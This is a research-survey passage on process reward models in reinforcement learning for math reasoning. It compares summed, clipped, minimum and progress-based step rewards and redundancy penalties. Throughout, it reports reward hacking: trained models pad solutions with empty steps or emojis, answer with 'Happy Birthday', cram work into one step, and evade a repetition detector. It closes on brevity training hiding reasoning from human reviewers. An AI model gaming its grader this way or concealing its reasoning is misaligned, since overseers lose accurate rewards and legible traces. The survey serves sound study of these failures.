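Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd detected faulty steps better when they came later in a solution, while prompted commercial models did about equally well throughout. More context seems to help a PRM, at least at first. But the study breaks down results by position only up to about the eleventh step, so it can't show whether this continues over a trace of 60 steps or more.

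## What happens when models are trained on these grades?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions, each earns a reward, and training makes the text of the best-rewarded solutions more likely. The simplest reward uses outcome grading, but developers have also added a PRM's step scores to show which parts of a solution deserve credit. The score for a redundant step then matters more than it does when ranking finished solutions, because the model will learn to write extra steps if they raise the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

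### Padding a solution to collect more reward

An early example comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on mathematics problems. The reward was a PRM's step scores added together, plus a bonus for the right answer. The model learned to write many short steps that didn't help solve the problem, and eventually steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training with only the bonus for right answers instead raised accuracy to 30.6%.

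In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" without doing any of these things, and the PRM scored the steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Later steps such as "Step nothing" scored 0.13, but the reward was the sum of the step scores, so even these steps increased it. The total was 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

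The scored pen example shows the same incentive. When neutral steps count as positive, the step scores add up to 6.74 for the seven-step solution and 2.94 for its three useful steps alone. Gao and colleagues' training gave 5 points for a right answer, so a solution with only those three steps would score 7.94. Nine empty steps scoring 0.95 each, followed by a wrong answer, would score 8.55.

The training labels made the PRM likely to give empty steps high scores. Gao and colleagues sampled eight continuations after each step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. If each continuation has a 50% chance of success, a step that contributes nothing is labelled correct 99.6% of the time.

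Gao and colleagues tried two common remedies on artificially padded solutions, and neither solved the problem. When they divided the total reward by the number of steps, a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times still scored higher than the original, presumably because that sentence scored well and raised the average. When they subtracted a penalty for each step, all three kinds of padding they tested could still score higher than the original solutions. A fixed penalty would have to exceed 0.95 to make the redundant steps in the pen example lower the total reward, which would leave almost no reward for the useful steps.

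### Putting a limit on the reward

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, Clip, replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. No step can then earn a positive reward. With a threshold of 0.9, every step in the pen example gets 0, and "Step nothing" costs 0.77 instead of earning 0.13.

Clip stops a model from gaining reward by padding, but it doesn't penalize redundant steps that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would penalize each redundant pen step by 0.02, but it would penalize a difficult, useful step that scores 0.85 by 0.12. The model would then lose more reward for attempting hard steps than for repeating easy ones.

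The second fix, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no process reward, because the bonus for the right answer already covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. For a solution with K steps, the total is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (rₖ₋₂ − rₖ₋₁) + rₖ₋₁ = r₁, where k = K.

When the rewards are added up, everything except the first step's score cancels. The pen solution gets a total of 0.95 with all seven steps and 0.98 with only the three useful ones, so padding no longer increases the total reward. The rewards from any later step onwards also add up to that step's score, however many steps follow. Delta still doesn't teach the model to leave out redundant steps, because a safe restatement with a high score gets as much credit as a useful calculation with the same score.

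The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH when it always picks the most likely next token and when it samples at random. The figures for summed scores come from the end of the first pass, because accuracy fell further afterwards.

| Reward | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
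| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta both prevented the collapse, but once padding was no longer rewarded, the PRM added little to the benefit of rewarding only right answers. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, using both fixes together changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, compared with rewarding only right answers, when the models picked the most likely token. With random sampling, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

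### Crediting a solution with its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also attribute the problem to adding up step scores. Researchers often use a PRM to rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, but add the scores up in training. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the minimum in training too. A step's credit is the lowest score from that step onwards, except that steps after the worst one get no credit. In an early blog version, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they rejected multiplying the scores because the product can't handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero when there are many steps.

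In practice, the total is a weighted sum of the step scores that is close to their minimum. Each score r gets a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T is 0.1, so low scores count most. The pen solution gets 0.961 with all seven steps and 0.980 with only the three useful ones. Adding ten more redundant steps that score 0.95 lowers the total slightly, to 0.954.

Summing the step grades and taking their minimum differ most clearly on a wrong solution. In a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number, the first three steps only planned the work, and the mistakes came later. Summing gave the first planning step an advantage of 2.54, so training would make that step much more likely. The steps that attempted the solution mostly got negative advantages. A model trained this way learns to plan without ever solving the problem. Taking the minimum instead gave the first step an advantage of −0.14,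 and the first wrong step got the largest reduction.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each rule. With summing, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five sets of problems had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% from rewarding only right answers. Combining the minimum with rewards for right answers on a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%.

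That last gain comes almost entirely from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more right answers out of 40. On the other four sets, the three methods average 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, which favours lucky results. There is strong evidence that the minimum prevents an early collapse, but only weak evidence that it produces a better model than rewarding right answers does.

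### From too many steps to none

Training on the minimum step score also failed eventually when right answers earned no reward. At training step 270, the PRM's reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. This time the model wrote too little and learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed.

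In another version of the training, the model ended up writing its whole response as one enormous step. Cheng and colleagues had compared each response with the average score per step of the others, which penalised responses with more steps. Without dividing its work, the model could write just as much while giving the PRM only one step to score.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar failures with Qwen2.5-7B. A supervised PRM led the model to write no reasoning steps, while an unsupervised one eventually led it to write one step and stop. The researchers then trained a third PRM on PRM800K solutions labeled by the unsupervised PRM. The third PRM prevented these trivial responses, but the model put its entire solution into one long step. A reward that depends on where steps begin and end can train the model to move those boundaries, so a falling step count is weak evidence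 that training has removed redundancy.

### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* argues that a step's reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the likelihood of success. This is a more direct way to stop padding. Suppose the likelihood starts at 50% and three useful steps raise it to 60%, 80% and 98%. Those steps get rewards of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.18. Four repetitions that leave the likelihood at 98% get nothing, whereas each would get 0.98 if the reward were the likelihood itself.

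Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a related reward. Their model estimates h, the probability that a step is wrong given that every earlier step was right. The step's reward is ln(1 − h), which is about −0.02 when h is 2% and −0.69 when h is 50%. Multiplying the (1 − h) terms gives the estimated probability that the whole solution is right, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of that probability.

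No step can earn a positive reward, and a perfect grader would give a harmless repetition exactly 0. Conditioning on the earlier steps being right also removes a flaw of ordinary products, which count a repeated calculation as another chance of error.

When Zhang and colleagues trained models with an ordinary PRM or with another method that ranks steps, rewards rose while accuracy fell and the text became almost entirely repetitive. Training with their own reward stayed stable. Without rewards for right answers, the resulting model scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.0% for Cheng and colleagues' method. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, but adding rewards for right answers lowered this to 33.3%. That is a difference of three answers out of 30, so the AIME results are weak evidence of which method is better.

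The trained model also used more phrases such as "let's check" per thousand tokens as its accuracy rose. So a reward that gives no credit for extra steps doesn't necessarily eliminate checking, but the phrase count doesn't measure how many of the checks were useful.

### Why useless text survives when only the answer counts

Rewarding only right answers avoids all these problems with step scores, but it doesn't remove redundant steps either. The reward applies to the whole solution, so a useless remark in a correct solution gets the same credit as the calculation that solved the problem.

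Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whether or not it restates the problem. Training makes restatements more likely when they appear in right solutions and less likely when they appear in wrong ones. Solutions with restatements are right no more often than average, so these effects cancel out over many solutions, and the model keeps restating the problem. Text that persists this way is sometimes called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

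Training can make useless text more common. Suppose a model uses method A in half of its solutions and method B in the other half. Method A is right 80% of the time and B only 40%. Because of an accident in its earlier training, the model adds a pointless remark to half of its A solutions and a tenth of its B solutions, or 30% overall. Training will favour A, and once the model always uses A, the share of solutions with the remark will have risen from 30% to 50%.

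This argument explains why outcome rewards may leave redundancy in place, but it doesn't predict how much there will be. It also holds only if the useless text doesn't lower accuracy, because training would gradually remove text that did.

Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which rewarding right answers did reward repetition. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-answer rewards and PRM rewards at twice the usual weight. The first long, highly repetitive responses with right answers appeared at training step 361. The answer checker gave them full marks, and by step 365 the training had collapsed. Giving such responses no reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed. Because the run also used PRM rewards, we can't attribute the collapse to outcome grading alone.

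### Does rewarding only right answers call for endless reasoning?

Zhai and colleagues go much further, claiming to have proved that if the reward ignores length, no policy (a rule for choosing the next action) with a finite expected number of steps can be optimal. If they are right, such a reward makes overthinking inevitable, whatever the model or training method.

In their mathematical model, solving a problem takes K successful advances. At each step, the policy can try to advance, idle or stop. Each attempt to advance succeeds independently with probability p, and idling does nothing. The reward is 1 if the policy has made at least K advances when it stops, and 0 otherwise.

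The proof starts with any policy that stops after a finite number of steps on average. A replacement policy copies it but keeps trying to advance whenever the original would have stopped too early, so the replacement is certain to succeed eventually. According to the proof, the original always has some chance of failure, because if it makes M attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^M. The replacement is therefore better, so the original can't be optimal.

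The mistake is in the probability of failure. The formula would be right if the number of attempts didn't depend on their results, but Zhai and colleagues allow the policy to choose each action based on what has happened so far. For example, a policy might try a problem that needs one advance until it succeeds. If it stopped after four attempts, the first three failed and the fourth succeeded, so the probability that all four failed is zero, not (1 − p)^4.

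This policy also disproves the theorem. It always succeeds, so no policy can do better, and it needs only 1/p attempts on average, or K/p for a problem that needs K advances. If K is 3 and p is 50%, that is six attempts. The proof's own replacement policy does the same. Its expected length is finite because it adds at most K/p attempts on average to a policy whose expected length was already finite.

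In this model, outcome grading still permits redundancy, though it doesn't require it. Once the policy has made enough advances, it receives the same reward whether it stops immediately or idles for another thousand steps.

The original claim would make more sense if the policy couldn't detect whether an attempt had succeeded, because each extra attempt would then raise the chance of success. If the problem needs one advance and p is 50%, five attempts give a 96.9% chance of success and ten give 99.9%. But the eleventh would add only 0.05 percentage points, too small an incentive to explain hundreds of unnecessary steps. The proof also can't make this assumption, because its replacement policy has to track how many advances it has made.

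Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they can often recognise a finished solution but can't confirm with certainty that it is right. A small length penalty creates an incentive to stop. If the penalty in the last example is 0.01 per attempt, the sixth attempt is still worthwhile, because it adds 0.016 to the chance of success. The seventh adds only 0.008, so the best policy stops after six.

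The mathematical model also assumes that an advance can't be undone and that idling can't lead to a wrong answer. But real language models sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones or run out of tokens. If each idle step had a 0.1% chance of spoiling a right answer, 100 idle steps would lower accuracy by 9.5%, and the outcome reward alone would favour stopping earlier.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that developers should never use a reward based only on outcomes. A length penalty may well be sensible because it saves tokens, but the theorem doesn't establish a need for one. Among other alternatives, they suggest rewarding each verified advance. That would work only if the grader reliably distinguished real advances from empty ones. Otherwise it would repeat the problem that Gao and colleagues found.

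### Penalising redundancy

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token or step in the trace, whether or not it is necessary. If the model also gets a reward for the right answer, it can learn by trial and error which steps to keep. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per step and the reward for a right answer is 1. Dropping a useless step increases the expected reward by 0.01, while dropping a step that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points reduces it by 0.19.

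The penalty becomes harmful when a step has only a small benefit. In the earlier example, a check raised accuracy from 80% to 82.6%, a gain of 0.026. If the check takes three steps, each penalized by 0.01, the total penalty is 0.030, so training will remove the check even though it isn't redundant, and accuracy will fall. This is a reasonable trade if tokens are expensive.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising only the steps that look redundant. Their methods use different signals, so they would penalise different parts of the pen solution.

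| Method | Sign of redundancy | Likely to penalise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace penalty | length | all seven steps | removes checks that help only occasionally |
| Chang and colleagues | text after the first appearance of the final answer | steps 4 to 6 | misses the restatement in step 1 |
| Nie and colleagues | the model's attention | depends on the model | a step can matter without receiving much attention |
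| *Stepwise Penalization* | no new high in confidence | possibly all seven | an easy answer may be certain from the start |
| *SCOPE-RL* | category chosen by a language model | steps 4 and 6, perhaps 1 and 5 | the grader makes mistakes |

A dependency graph could find redundancy both before and after the answer, but every arrow it missed could put a penalty on necessary work.

*SCOPE-RL* multiplies three terms to get its process reward. The first grows with the density of useful steps, the second shrinks as the shares of four kinds of low-value or faulty steps increase, and the third mildly favours short solutions. Multiplying the terms prevents a short but useless response from earning much. If usefulness is 0 and conciseness is 1, their average is 0.5 but their product is 0. *SCOPE-RL* also caps each penalty so that one kind of step can't reduce the reward to zero by itself.

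Because the penalties depend on the share of steps that are redundant, however, a model could reduce its penalty by adding steps that the judge mistakes for useful ones. The preference for short solutions only mildly discourages this. Graders still miss many redundant steps, so this is a risk in training, where the model has thousands of chances to find text that the judge misclassifies.

Some rewards penalise repetition only when the answer is wrong. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a single problem whose answer is 117. Partial progress earns partial credit, and the researchers expected models to collect it by repeating early steps. They therefore deduct 0.3 if the reasoning repeats itself without reaching 117. This stops the model from relying on partial credit, but a solution that repeats itself and then reaches 117 loses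 nothing.

It isn't clear that identifying redundant steps works better than favouring short solutions. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on solutions with merged steps wrote longer solutions than a model trained to reproduce the shortest correct ones, and got only one more of the 500 MATH-500 problems right.

### Cutting before the answer and cutting after it

Zhen and colleagues divide a trace at the first correct answer, which suggests that a penalty could target the text before that point or the text after it. The later text is probably safer to cut, because the model has already worked out the answer. In Kang and colleagues' data, later text raised average accuracy by only a few points, so removing all of it should lower accuracy by roughly that much. Removing earlier text could lower accuracy by more, because a sentence that looks like filler may be the one that makes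 the model change its method, as Bogdan and colleagues found with sentences expressing doubt.

Lee and Yu's experiment also supports this, since accuracy fell by more than five points when they deleted steps that seemed to make little progress. But they edited finished traces from a different model, and early exit in other experiments lowered accuracy by nearly as much. We can't tell from these results how much more accuracy a model would lose from training that targets the text before the answer.

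Training can also have effects that don't show up when steps are cut from a finished trace. A model that no longer checks its answer may learn to work more carefully before reaching it, which would reduce the loss in accuracy. But removing every check from the training data could also make the first answer worse, since Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more checks made first answers more accurate.

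### Filtering the training data

Instead of using reinforcement learning, developers can use step-level grades to choose which solutions a model learns to imitate. This avoids the worst reward hacking, because the grader scores a fixed set of solutions and the model has no chance to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Xia and colleagues used ReasonEval to select solutions for training. A model trained on the selected solutions reached 21.8% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for a random subset of the same size and 22.2% for the full set. Selection therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost with the random subset, while using fewer examples than the full set. It didn't beat the full set, so there is no sign that training on the rejected solutions was harmful. If the filter removed mistakes as well as redundancy, the 1.5-point gain over the random subset could come from removing either.

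### What readers may lose

Penalizing visible reasoning could also make it less informative to people. The penalty applies to what the model writes, and a model can do some of its work without writing it down. The experiments with filler tokens show that some large models can compute useful results while writing meaningless text. A model trained to be brief might skip from the question to the answer, or leave out a doubt that still affects what it does next. The trace would then look cleaner but show less of how the model reached its answer, so a person looking for mistakes would have less to examine. Developers who want to save tokens and keep the reasoning readable would therefore have to test both. They could test readability by asking people to find errors in traces from before and after training.
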